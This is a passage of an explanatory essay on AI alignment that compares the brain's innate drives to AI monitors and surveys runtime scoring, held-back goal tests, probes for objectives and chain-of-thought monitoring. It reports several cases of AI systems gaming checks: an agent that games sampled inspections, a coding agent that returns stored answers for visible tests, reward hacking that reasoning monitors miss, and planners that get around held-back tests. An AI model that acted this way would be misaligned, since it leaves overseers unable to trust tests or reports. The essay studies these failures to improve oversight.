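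Innate drives can also stop serving fitness when the environment changes. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. The climate has warmed and the plants now grow at a different time, but the caribou still migrate at the same time. The paper's human example is the appetite for calorie-dense food when processed sugar is abundant.

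It is less clear how much this implies about AI. A commenter on *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution* argues that contraception is weak evidence, because selection in mammals usually needs thousands of years to produce a noticeable trait and has had no time to respond. AI developers can correct a model far sooner, which is a good reason not to use evolution to predict how often training will fail. Until selection responds, though, individual brains still check their plans against the old drives.

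The comparison also depends on what counts as training. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as the training process and a person as the trained agent, so contraception is a failure of inner alignment. Byrnes treats a single lifetime as the training and compares the genome to code that programmers write, including the reward function. In *The technical alignment problem*, he places the inner gap between the innate drives and the learned predictions about them. Contraception then belongs to the outer gap, because the drives reward sex without reproduction. The brain's check can correct only the inner gap, as when a surprising taste brings an assessor into line with the drives. No experience within a lifetime changes the drives to match fitness.

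### A monitor that relies on the learner's concepts

Even the inner gap is hard to close, because the Steering Subsystem has no model of the world. It can detect sugar on the tongue, but it has no detector for "a scientist whose work I admire". Yet people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of one. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint by Byrnes, calls this a symbol grounding problem: how can innate circuits respond to concepts that the brain has to learn? Byrnes proposes that the Thought Assessors translate these concepts for the innate circuits. The monitor therefore gets information about plans only through predictors that learned from the same experience as the planner and use the same concepts.

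These predictors can generalize wrongly in several ways. A history of punishment for lying may look exactly like a history of punishment for getting caught, so an assessor can learn either lesson. It can also attribute an outcome to the wrong cause. In an example from *The technical alignment problem*, Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, and that person will later flinch at Jessa. The learner may also not yet have a concept that matches what the innate circuit responds to, so the credit has to go to a different concept.

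New ideas are even harder to assess, because an assessor has no training data on them and has to estimate a score from parts of older thoughts. Yet an intelligent agent is useful partly because it has new ideas. An agent's concepts can also change as it learns. Byrnes imagines an AI whose goal is to do what its human wants. At first it assumes the human's wishes are consistent, but years later it learns enough psychology to see that they conflict. The goal no longer has a clear meaning, and nobody could have predicted when this would happen. Byrnes has suggested that an AI should seek clarification when a change in its concepts makes its goal unclear.

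The valence assessor plays the same role as the critic in CoinRun, which learned to value the end wall instead of the coin. The brain has an advantage over that agent because innate senses keep correcting the assessor during life. But the correction usually comes after the event, so it can make a second slice of bad cake less appealing but comes too late to stop a plan that can't be undone.

Even an assessor that predicted reward perfectly would be a problem, because it would give a very high score to a plan for seizing control of the reward circuits. An assessor that made errors would, by definition, be misaligned with the drives. Byrnes concludes that designers should want an update only if it moves the assessor's judgements closer to what they intended, even if the assessor becomes worse at predicting reward.

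### What neuroscience supports and disputes

The strongest evidence for a division of this kind comes from recent atlases of the mouse brain, which classify neurons by the genes they use. Several teams found the greatest variety of cell types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, although the cortex and cerebellum contain far more neurons. Chen and Macosko propose that a learning system can grow by repeating the same few units, whereas every innate reflex or drive needs its own circuitry. Their interpretation isn't independent support for Byrnes, because they credit him with inspiring the idea and thank him for help with the writing. Their preprint also has not yet passed peer review. Finding many cell types in a region would show that it is specialized, but not that it vetoes thoughts.

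Other findings support parts of the theory. Stimulating specific groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itch or something like loneliness, and patients with electrodes in the midbrain or hypothalamus have reported despair and shame. Motives that seem lofty may therefore originate in the same brain regions as hunger. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, which fits the idea of many separate assessors, each with its own training signal.

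Songbirds come closest to having an internal monitor. As Asterisk describes, a young bird memorizes a tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times, while its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note came out closer to the memorized version or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, its brain suppresses these error signals. The urge to copy is innate, but the bird learns the standard it checks itself against from another bird. This shows that a brain can base reward on an internal comparison, though the bird is evaluating sounds it has already made, not plans.

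The same essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and says that testing it would probably take large brain-mapping projects. In 2024 Byrnes deleted a passage on the anatomy because most of it was wrong.

The sharpest dispute is over whether the cortex learns from scratch. In what he calls a caricatured summary, Byrnes counts the neuroscientists Randall O'Reilly and Jeff Hawkins as broadly agreeing with him that it does. He expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and from the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, whose traditions hold that evolution built specialized modules into the mind. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* reports that most neuroscientists accept at least some specialization of brain functions, but that doesn't settle the dispute,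 because a region can become specialized through learning.

Puberty, body fat and social dominance all alter the strength of innate drives. These changes in the Steering Subsystem are less of a problem for Byrnes's account than they might seem. He compares them to a video game updating a player's inventory, which changes a stored value but involves no learning about the world.

If even a few concepts are innate, as Pinker's side argues, the genome could connect innate drives to them directly, and the brain's monitor would depend less on learned predictors. Byrnes thinks this can't work for a concept that the cortex has to learn, because the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will hold it. Engineers who train a network don't know in advance where it will store a concept either, but they can inspect it after training.

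## Why not keep scoring the agent with its training objective during use?

In Byrnes's theory, the innate part of the brain keeps scoring thoughts throughout a person's life. Engineers usually stop computing the training objective when training ends. They could keep computing it during use and stop the agent whenever its score drops too low, so they wouldn't have to invent a new standard for the monitor.

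Koen Holtman, a systems architect who researches AI safety, proposed continuing to score the agent with its training objective during use. He made the proposal in the discussion of *The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), a forum post that Hubinger and colleagues based on a section of their paper. He thought they were too pessimistic about the gap between the training objective and the agent's own objective. Training already requires a computable score, and Holtman expected that engineers could usually still compute it while the agent runs.

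### The proposal and the reply

Holtman's example is an agent that has learned to drive, either on real roads or in a racing game. While the agent drives, the monitor scores it with the training objective. If the score gets very low, a safety protocol takes over and might stop the car. Engineers set this threshold by looking at the scores from training.

Scoring during use could have worked on the agent that followed its partner to the coloured spheres in the wrong order. A monitor comparing the agent's falling rewards with its training rewards could have stopped it after a few bad visits.

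Another participant in the discussion replied that the monitor may be able to score an action only after the agent has taken it. If the action is catastrophic, finding out afterwards that it was bad does little good.

Holtman answered that this reply seemed to assume an objective that gives a single pass or fail at the end of a run, such as whether the car ever crashed. He had in mind objectives that add up small amounts during the run, so the monitor can compute the score so far at any moment. He did not claim that this would catch everything. A bad score is a useful warning, but the score covers only what has already happened, so a good one doesn't guarantee that the next action will be good.

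CoinRun's reward is closer to the pass-or-fail kind, because only the coin earns points. An agent that has just run past the coin has a score of zero, and so does one about to touch it. A monitor could detect the failure only after the level ended, or after several levels without a coin.

### Two invented cases

The following cases are invented, but they show how much depends on the kind of harm. In the first, a driving agent gets a score every second for staying in the middle of the marked lane, keeping to the speed limit and not hitting anything. In training the score had a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The engineers set the stop three standard deviations below the mean:

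1.0 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4

At some roadworks, old lane markings lead towards a concrete barrier. The agent follows them at a legal speed, exactly in the middle of the lane, and its score stays at 1.0 until the impact. The score then drops sharply, and the monitor sends a stop command only after the car has crashed.

The score was exactly average before the impact, so a faster monitor would have had no low score to react to. Raising the threshold wouldn't have helped much either, because a threshold high enough to stop the car would also have stopped it during roughly half of its ordinary driving, assuming the training scores were spread evenly around the mean.

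Scoring the agent during use could have warned the engineers if the agent had first met a milder version of the problem. Suppose worn markings on another road had led it onto the verge. The score would have dropped without a crash, and the engineers could have taken the car out of service. But nothing ensures that a mild case comes before a fatal one.

In the second case, a robot that values sweeping starts to scatter dust over a clean floor. Its score depends on how much of the floor is free of dust at that moment, scaled to have the same mean, standard deviation and threshold as the car's. As the dust spreads, the score falls by 0.1 a minute. After six minutes it reaches 0.4 and the monitor stops the robot, leaving the owner with a dusty floor that someone can sweep.

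The robot would have stopped much later if the monitor had averaged the score over the whole session. Suppose the robot had cleaned for an hour with a score of 1.0 and then made a mess that immediately dropped the score to zero. After another t minutes, the average would be 60/(60 + t), which doesn't fall to 0.4 until t reaches 90. Engineers who want a quick stop therefore need to score only the last few minutes and set the threshold from training scores measured over equally short periods.

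### When stopping afterwards is enough

The stop worked on the robot because the harm built up slowly, someone could undo it, and it lowered the score. If the robot had been dripping bleach on a carpet, six minutes would have been too long, even if the score had fallen in the same way. The dust score would not have changed if the robot had been emptying the plant pot.

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses a related condition in *Low Stakes Alignment* to describe when it is enough to correct an AI system after it has behaved badly. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only care about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

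Christiano uses ρ for the most damage one decision can do and k for the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from new data, so ρk is the most damage the system can do before retraining. Over T decisions, he wants the system to do worse than an aligned one by at most a constant times ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall allowed per decision shrinks as T grows. If ρ is 1, k is 10 and the constant is 1, it is 0.1 after 10,000 decisions and 0.01 after a million.

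Mathematicians can prove a bound of this kind for some simple learning problems, but for neural networks Christiano relies on an informal argument. His argument also assumes a good objective.

The same reasoning applies to a monitor that stops the agent, if k counts the decisions before the stop. The sweeping robot makes many small movements in six minutes, but each one adds only a little dust. For the car, a single decision can kill someone, so ρk is too large even if k is 1.

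However, low-stakes situations can still be unsafe. Christiano imagines a world where safeguards force any big change to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous harm there if people couldn't understand the steps. A monitor would help only if its score fell as things got worse, and it can take years to find out whether some decisions were right.

### Scores that need labels or a simulator

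Engineers who can compute a score in training may lack the information to compute it during use. Holtman acknowledged this problem for objectives that rely on people labelling every training example, but expected it to be uncommon among agents that plan a sequence of actions towards a goal. Language models tuned on human preferences have become an important exception, because nobody can rate every answer or tool call while the model is working.

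A training score computed in a simulator can also be hard to reproduce during use. A driving simulator contains the exact position of every car and kerb, and the score can use those positions directly. On a real road, the monitor has to estimate them from cameras and other sensors. If it finds the lane with the same software as the agent, misleading markings will cause the same error in both.

Engineers could train a second model to predict the missing score. Hubinger and colleagues consider building such a model into the agent itself, and they point out that the training data would still not determine what it should predict in unfamiliar situations. The same problem arises if the model is part of a monitor, where its predictions matter most in unfamiliar situations.

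An option that takes less work is to have people score a sample of the agent's actions. A small simulation by Holtman shows how this can fail. An agent runs a factory that can make petrol or electric cars. The training objective favours electric cars, but the agent values only petrol cars. An inspector looks at every nth action and reprograms the agent if it has made a petrol car.

When the inspector checked every tenth action out of 25, the agent made electric cars for the two inspected actions and petrol cars for the other 23. When the inspector checked every action, the agent made one petrol car, was caught, and made electric cars from then on. The simulation shows that a misaligned agent can get a perfect score on a sample if it can predict which actions are in the sample. Unpredictable inspections would make this harder. The simulation doesn't show that training would produce such an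 agent, because Holtman wrote the agent's goal by hand and let it plan around the inspections.

### Errors in the training objective

Scoring an agent with its training objective during use can only detect departures from that objective. In the environments that produced Hacker-Opus, a monitor with the same scoring rules would have given a successful cheat a good score. It might also have stopped an agent that didn't cheat because it failed too often.

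A training objective can also be good enough for training but not for monitoring. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Alex Turner argues that a loss function doesn't have to capture what the designers want, because it is used to shape the agent's internal workings. He distinguishes this from "robust grading", which would require an objective that remains safe when a smart agent directly optimizes for it. Turner thinks robust grading is unnecessary and looks harder to achieve than solving the alignment problem.

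If he is right, designers can train a good agent with an imperfect score, but they can't assume the same score will work for monitoring the agent in use. For example, giving a robot a point for every square metre of dusty floor it sweeps might teach it to clean very well in rooms where it can't scatter dust. But if a monitor used the same score, a robot that kept dirtying the floor and sweeping it again would get excellent marks.

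### What a high score says about the agent's goal

High scores from a monitor may mislead people into thinking that the agent has the right goal. In the notation from the first section, training uses the objective T to rank whole agents by their average results, while the agent uses its goal D to rank the options it is considering, such as plans or imagined outcomes. Because T and D rank different kinds of thing, there is no direct way to check whether the two rankings agree.

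It seems meaningful to ask whether the two objectives agree, though some critics of Hubinger and colleagues conclude that it may not be. Suppose one robot's goal is to turn the world into paperclips and another's is to turn it into staples. Each robot ranks only its own actions, but their goals conflict because both robots are trying to change the same world. An observer can compare the goals by ranking the same outcomes according to each.

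Suppose the dust collector could either vacuum the floor, which would collect 3 grams of dust and clean another fifth of the room, or empty the plant pot, which would collect 200 grams of soil and clean nothing. The robot's drive would make it prefer the pot, even though vacuuming the floor has the higher dust score. To make this comparison, the observer needs a version of the training objective that scores a single outcome instead of an agent's average. The observer must also know what the robot values and which real outcome each plan would lead to.

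Hubinger and colleagues mention an experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues calculated a true reward and a learned reward for the same stretches of behaviour and plotted one against the other. If the two rise together, this suggests that they are aligned. However, the method needs a learned reward that researchers can read out as a number, and most agents don't provide one.

Holtman's monitor evaluates what the agent did, so it needs only the score for single outcomes. This makes the monitor much easier to build, but a high score doesn't show what the agent's goal is. For example, the dust collector gets a high score in every room without a plant.

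The score and the agent's estimates may also cover different periods of time. Suppose an agent earns one point for each second it spends at the top of a playground slide. If it is at the top but about to slip down for good, it earns one point now and nothing afterwards. If it is at the foot of the ladder and will reach the top in a second, it earns nothing now but could then earn 100 points over the next 100 seconds. A monitor that used only the current score would raise a false alarm about the climb and miss the coming fall.

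Reinforcement learning handles this difference by distinguishing reward, which an agent gets now, from value, which includes the reward still to come. Leaving out chance and any discount for later rewards, the two are related by the Bellman equation:

value now = reward now + value of the next situation

At the top of the slide, the value is 1 + 0 = 1. At the foot of the ladder, it is 0 + 100 = 100. Engineers can therefore test whether an agent's estimates of value fit the training reward, even though value and reward are different quantities. But to test an estimate against real rewards, they have to let the agent act and see what rewards it receives, which is too late if they needed to prevent the action.

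## Can a plan be tested against goals it was not optimised for?

A monitor can check a planning agent's plan before the agent carries out any of it, without waiting for rewards. But the goal that the designers gave the planner is a poor standard for the check. The planner has already searched for a plan that satisfies that goal, so the plan will pass even if the goal leaves out something important.

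Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher formerly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested another standard in *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025). Designers would describe the outcome they want in more ways than should be necessary, give the planner only part of the description, and test the finished plan against the rest. He published the idea partly because he thought it probably had fatal flaws and wanted readers to find them.

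### Goodhart's law

The proposal is a response to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of a university department that judges its research by the number of papers it publishes. At first the count and the quality of the research rise together. Then the researchers start publishing many variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

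Neth analyses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited, so getting more of one good thing eventually means having less of another. In his simplest example, the true value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and the resources allow any combination where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best choice is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A planner that maximizes only happiness gets x to about 4.25 and leaves y at 0. If the world started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, so maximizing a proxy doesn't always do harm. But in this model, it always reduces whatever the proxy omits to its lowest possible level.

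Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed a similar pattern in language models. They trained the models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a second model, the judge, uses to grade each answer. They then had a stronger judge, not used in training, grade answers to a separate set of medical questions. In one run, both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined. The training judge's score climbed to 72% and so did not reveal the decline.

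### Holding part of the goal back

A machine-learning model is overfitted when it fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. To detect this, engineers set aside some validation data and test the model on it after training. A good score is convincing because training did not optimise for it. Gillen thinks a plan that exploits a loophole in its goal resembles an overfitted model, so a similar test might expose it.

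Unlike a dataset, a goal such as "bring me some coffee" has no spare examples to hold back for testing, so designers have to add descriptions of the outcome, of the kind of plan that should lead to it, and of its later consequences. Suppose they want a machine to copy a strawberry down to its cells. They could tell the planner what the copy should look like from various angles and roughly what chemicals each tiny volume should contain. To test the plan, they could hold back the number and types of cells, a ban on building machines that copy themselves, and a requirement that the world outside the room stay the same.

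In Gillen's coffee example, the target goal is that the user has hot coffee on the desk in five minutes. The plan in this table is invented, but the held-back conditions are from his list. The robot expects the study door to stick, so it plans to break the door down. It also plans to make spare cups on every ring of the cooker in case it spills one.

| Held-back condition | What the plan would do | Result |
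|---|---|---|
| The building's energy, water and gas use stays within normal bounds | Run every ring on the cooker | Fail |
| There are no loud noises in the house | Break down the door | Fail |
| The number of people in the house stays the same | Nothing to change it | Pass |
| The coffee grounds come from the cupboard | Use those grounds | Pass |

The plan achieves the target goal and provides more coffee than required, but the monitor finds two violations. The gate therefore withholds the plan, which prevents damage to the door. The designers also learn that their goal was incomplete.

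Evaluators have to choose the held-back conditions carefully. If a condition is nearly the same as one the planner was given, the plan will pass because the planner optimised for almost the same thing. Yang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they left out a random selection of criteria at each training step to stop their models from exploiting the rubric. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, two that measure the same thing are both absent only 25% of the time. They therefore grouped similar criteria and left them out together, which improved the results further.

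A condition that has too little to do with the target goal causes the opposite problem. In the model that Neth analyses, a planner that maximizes happiness would fail any held-back requirement for beauty, because it has no reason to put any resources into beauty. A held-back condition is most useful if achieving the target properly should also satisfy it. For example, getting the strawberry's chemistry right should also produce roughly the right cells.

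A plan can also pass because both parts of the description omit the same thing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that strong judges using a rubric preferred a trained model's answers, while strong judges without the rubric preferred the answers from before training. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and more careful checking against the rubric would not have revealed these faults.

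### Held-back tests for coding agents

The closest thing to a large trial of this idea comes from programming. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write 30 kinds of program, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that used those features in combination. The hidden tests required nothing beyond the written specification.

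Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One agent was supposed to build a compiler, which translates code into instructions a machine can run, but it wrote a program that recognized the visible test files and returned stored answers. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The agent had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it in favour of the program that scored higher on the visible tests.

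Such blatant cheating was rare. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features worked separately but not together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also cautions that failing hidden tests after passing visible ones is not by itself evidence of cheating. A gate can still reasonably reject the database because it doesn't work, but the failure reveals little about the agent's motives.

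In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) counted how often hidden tests misjudged coding agents' solutions. They withheld 30% of the tests for each programming problem, up to ten, without telling the agents. On 145 clearly stated problems, six of Claude Code's solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Two of these were false alarms, because the attempts were honest. The hidden tests also missed three solutions that passed every test by using shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem. A language model that read the code did better, with one false alarm and no known misses across the agents in this part of the study, though the researchers couldn't check every solution by hand.

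These tests ran finished programs, which is usually harmless. Gillen's monitor has to predict what a plan would do, using the same model of the world as the planner. If that model wrongly predicts that breaking down a door is quiet, the monitor will make the same mistake.

### The cost in inventive plans

If the coffee robot instead orders from the café next door, someone has to deliver the coffee, the user has to pay for it, and nobody uses the kettle. The user might be delighted, even though this violates at least three conditions on Gillen's list.

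A commenter on the post argued that people call a surprising plan clever when they like the result and an exploit when they don't, so a system that blocks exploits will also block clever plans. Gillen replied that the two differ because an exploit takes advantage of a gap between the stated goal and what people want. If the held-back conditions include only things people want, they won't block a good plan.

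This reply works for the condition about noise, since most people want a quiet house. But Gillen's list also requires the robot to use the kettle in the kitchen, which is only how people expect coffee to be made. The commenter pointed out this distinction, and Gillen conceded that he may have included too many expectations. Designers could leave expectations out, but checking them can catch a harmful plan when nobody thought to list the harm.

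How much harm a refusal does also depends on what happens afterwards. The commenter wanted each failure to lead to an investigation and cited the physicist Richard Feynman's account of the Space Shuttle's software. An independent group tested the finished software as a sceptical customer would. The engineers treated any error the group found as very serious and studied how it had arisen. This had happened only about six times. Under a similar procedure for the robot, someone would review the café plan and could approve it, though the review would delay the coffee.

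### How the test loses its force

Designers can spoil the test by rewriting the goal each time a plan fails. If each bad plan has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Gillen compares rewriting the goal in this way to training on the validation data.

Including more of the description in the target goal may not help either. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9 for the database task but grew by 25 points for the compiler task.

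The test also becomes less useful if the planner knows about it, because a clever planner will work around it. For example, the coffee robot could run its extra cooker rings from a neighbour's electricity supply so that the building's own energy use stayed normal. Once the planner aims to meet the held-back conditions, they are effectively part of its target, and meeting them is no longer independent evidence. Training an agent to meet these conditions could have the same effect.

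The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked hard to get around a scorer that, as far as anyone could tell, did not exist. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) cites other reports of leading models exploiting previously unknown flaws in their test environments. Keeping the test conditions secret may therefore not be enough if the planner can guess that it is being tested.

### A goal that includes its own test

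To deal with a planner that knows about the test, Gillen proposes giving the agent a goal that depends on a fact. An agent could, for instance, want diamonds if all swans are white and knowledge if they aren't. The goal he has in mind is "g if g is correctly specified, otherwise shut down". His semi-formal version uses these variables:

- g is the target goal, and q is the held-back validation goal.
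- WM is the world model. WM(p, g) is true if plan p would achieve g.
- O is the optimizer. O(WM, g) is the plan it finds for g.
- h is the proposition that g is correctly specified.
- u is the agent's whole goal: g if h is true, otherwise shutdown.

The agent may learn about h in only one way, by finding out whether a plan made purely for g would also satisfy q. It therefore evaluates:

WM(O(WM, g), q)

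The agent first makes a plan for u. It doesn't yet know whether h is true, so the plan begins by running the optimizer again for g alone and checking the resulting inner plan against q. The agent pursues g if the inner plan passes and shuts down if it fails. The coffee robot would find that its inner plan involved breaking down a door, and would shut down.

This test works only if the inner planner believes its plan will be carried out directly. Gillen calls this a load-bearing assumption but considers it reasonable, because agents often simulate others who know different things, as game-playing programs do when they predict an opponent's moves. One commenter suggested having the inner planner plan for a copy of the world in which the agent's code contains no validation check. But if such a plan edited the agent's code, the same keystrokes might damage the check in the real world, where the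 code is different.

The agent also needs a reason not to rig the test. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that h is true. It assigns a value of 1 to achieving g if h is true, 0.5 to shutting down if h is false, and 0 to doing the wrong one of the two. If the test is reliable, the expected values are:

Run the test honestly: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

Fake a pass and pursue g: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70

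The agent would prefer h to be true, but faking a pass can't make h true. Gillen compares this to a patient who may hope for a negative result on a medical test but won't tamper with the test, because the result determines what to do next.

If the engineers get h wrong, so that it only records whether the plan passed, the agent has an incentive to fake a pass, because that would make h true and earn the full value of 1. Gillen suggests adding an "escape valve" by making shutdown worth more than g. If shutdown were worth 2, the agent would do best by faking a failure and switching itself off, which is useless but probably less dangerous. Another commenter joked that such an agent might create copies of itself to shut them down too. The designers would need to define shutdown carefully enough to rule this out.

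*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) had already formalized much of this problem. It studies agents that learn what their goal is while pursuing it. In the paper's terms, this learning is uninfluenceable if it consists of finding out facts about the environment. An instruction to pursue the goal that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago meets this condition, but an instruction to pursue whatever goal the envelope contains an hour from now does not, because the agent can write the note itself.

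In one experiment, an agent could become a banker for a reward of 10 or a doctor for a reward of 1, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. It was supposed to ask a parent which goal was right, and both parents would have said "doctor". Until it asked, it gave each goal half the weight. The agent learned to go straight for the banker's money without asking, for an apparent reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the parents' standard, it earned −0.1. When the researchers defined the right goal as what the mother would say if asked, the agent went straight for the doctor's stethoscope and earned 0.9.

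Gillen's h is similar in form, because it depends on what would happen if the optimizer made a plan for g "right now". That moment has to stay fixed, or the agent could change the conditions first. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to rig it. Designers would therefore have to decide a great deal in advance.

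### Preferences about the test result

Another commenter argued that an agent with complete preferences, one that can rank any two outcomes or count them as equally good, would still have a reason to influence the test. To be useful, the agent must prefer some plan A+ to another plan A, so it can't consider both exactly as good as shutting down. If A is as good as shutdown, A+ is better, and the agent might try to make A+ pass. If A+ is as good as shutdown, the agent might try to make A fail, because A is worse.

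Gillen replied that the objection leaves h out of the outcomes. The agent in the worked example can rank every combination of h and action, and it still does best by testing honestly. The objection still holds if h only records the test result, but his reply seems to answer it if h is a fact the agent can't influence. Gillen acknowledges that such a fact could be very difficult to specify in an advanced AI's world model.

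The commenter favoured agents with incomplete preferences, which would have no preference between outcomes that differ in whether the plan passed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a drawback of a related design. Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins without preferring longer runs to shorter ones, so that the agents would have no reason to resist shutdown. Such agents choose the length of a run at random, even when a longer run would let them collect far more coins.

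The commenter also doubted that an agent would value an honest result unless it already wanted what people want. Gillen answered that u makes the result useful to the agent even when g is badly specified. But this holds only if the agent has the goal u, and training might instead produce a proxy drive that correlates with u in training. Gillen says engineers would need a good understanding of an AI's algorithm before they could build the scheme into it. Without that, they can still check an agent's plans from outside, but they can't count on the agent to want an honest test.

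## Can a monitor read the motivation itself?

Gillen's scheme works only if the agent wants an honest test, and training may have given it some other drive. A monitor that could read the drive directly would not need the agent's cooperation, or have to wait for a situation where the drive and the intended objective lead to different behavior. The dust collector values dust in its vacuum cleaner even in rooms without a plant, so an engineer might discover the drive before the robot came near one.

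### Between the goal and the outcome

In *Towards a solution to the alignment problem via objective detection and evaluation*, alignment researcher Paul Colognese worked out what reading a system's motivation would require. He starts from the intuition that a system can't build a factory or run a business by accident. It has to plan, and to plan, it must first have an internal objective that corresponds to the outcome. Because the objective exists for some time before the outcome, an overseer who notices it can intervene.

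To do this reliably, the overseer would have to be able to detect every objective the system has, including any that develop during use, evaluate whether pursuing them would turn out well, and shut the system down in time. Colognese argues that these abilities would be enough to keep a system from ever achieving an "irreversibly bad" objective, such as disabling its off-switch. To make the system useful as well, the overseer would also need to write good objectives into it or select for them in training.

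Colognese doesn't think watching behaviour is enough, because systems with different objectives can behave identically. He expects the overseer to need interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what happens inside a network.

One commenter said the post felt like "building a castle in the air" because it spends so much time assuming useful abilities. The commenter wanted Colognese to break these abilities into smaller pieces so that researchers could find out whether any of them was too hard or didn't make sense. Colognese partly agreed. His post leaves "objective" undefined, and he doubts that its assumptions hold exactly as stated.

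Even an overseer with all these abilities would miss some harm. The car that followed old lane markings into a barrier wasn't trying to crash, so an overseer would have found no objective of crashing. Colognese acknowledges that his proposal covers only bad outcomes that a system is trying to bring about.

### Looking for cheese in a network

In a follow-up, *High-level interpretability* (2023), Colognese defined an objective more concretely, as the criterion an agent uses internally to select actions that lead to its target. He then looked for such criteria in the maze-running mice from the experiments by Langosco and colleagues. A neural network processes an image in layers, and the numbers each layer produces are called activations. A mouse that reaches the cheese without backtracking must use the cheese's position to choose its path, so the activations should contain that position.

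He used probes to find it. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict one thing from another network's activations. They record the activations for many maze images, label each image with the position of the cheese, train the probe on some of these examples and test it on the rest. If it predicts well, the activations contain the position in a form that a simple model can extract. Training the probe doesn't change the mouse's network.

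Colognese compared a mouse that goes to the cheese, a mouse that goes to the top-right corner, and an untrained network. In the middle and later layers, where he expected the network to choose its actions, probes located the cheese best in the mouse that goes to the cheese. He then added a red gem to that mouse's mazes. Probes on the later layers could still find the cheese, but they found the gem about as poorly as they did in an untrained network.

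A simple monitor could use these scores. Colognese describes letting a mouse take one step in each of 1,500 mazes, training probes on the recorded activations, and shutting the mouse down if the probes can find the gem more easily than the cheese.

However, a mouse that avoids cheese also has to know where the cheese is, so the probe can't distinguish seeking from avoiding. The designers also have to guess in advance which objects the mouse might seek. The method failed on the corner-seeking mouse, which has the best-known proxy drive, because Colognese found the position of the top-right corner in all the networks. His probes could show that this mouse makes little use of the cheese, but not what it seeks instead.

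A commenter pointed out a more basic problem with interpreting the scores. The original image always contains at least as much information about the cheese as any later layer, so a probe measures how easy the information is to extract, not how much of it there is. Probes located the cheese better than chance even in the untrained network, which had not learned any goal. A high score therefore shows that the cheese's position is available to the agent, but not that the agent uses it as a goal.

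*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* describes a gap between how people explain a system's behaviour, by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and how interpretability research explains it, by describing the steps that compute the network's output. This gap is likely to make motivations harder to read in language models, because researchers need to know what a desire looks like in those steps before they can build a probe for it. With a cheese-seeking mouse, they can at least start from the cheese's position in the image, but a desire to please the grader has no such position. A probe may also fail on inputs unlike its training examples.

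### What the agent writes while it reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor, usually another language model, can read it. This is how METR learned why agents had attacked Hugging Face. The monitor doesn't need access to the model's activations, and the reasoning may include an explicit motive. But when training scores only the answer, the reasoning doesn't have to include what the model has learned to aim for.

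Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested what happens to the reasoning when the reward is wrong. They trained each of three language models on three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a faulty one:

- In the length task, the prompt set a word limit, but the faulty reward went to answers that exceeded it.
- In the judging task, the model scored two responses that people had liked equally. The faulty reward favoured whichever response came from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.
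- In the coding task, the faulty reward went to programs that passed at least one test and failed at least one.

The correctly and wrongly trained versions received the same prompts, so the monitor couldn't detect the faulty reward from a hint in the prompt. The monitor received the task and the reasoning, but not the final answer.

On average, the models with the faulty reward hacked it in 87% of their attempts, compared with 5% for the correctly trained models. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the length task, some models reasoned mainly about staying within the limit and then wrote three times that length. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". In the judging task, the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response, and a stronger monitor caught no more hacks than a weaker one.

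These models weren't necessarily hiding anything. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model mostly reasons about what is in its prompt, while training pushes its answers towards whatever earns reward. They also gave the wrongly trained models' reasoning to the original model, which had never learned to hack. In the length task, that model often wrote too much as well, because the reasoning listed so many topics to cover. So reasoning can lead to the rewarded behaviour without stating that behaviour as an aim.

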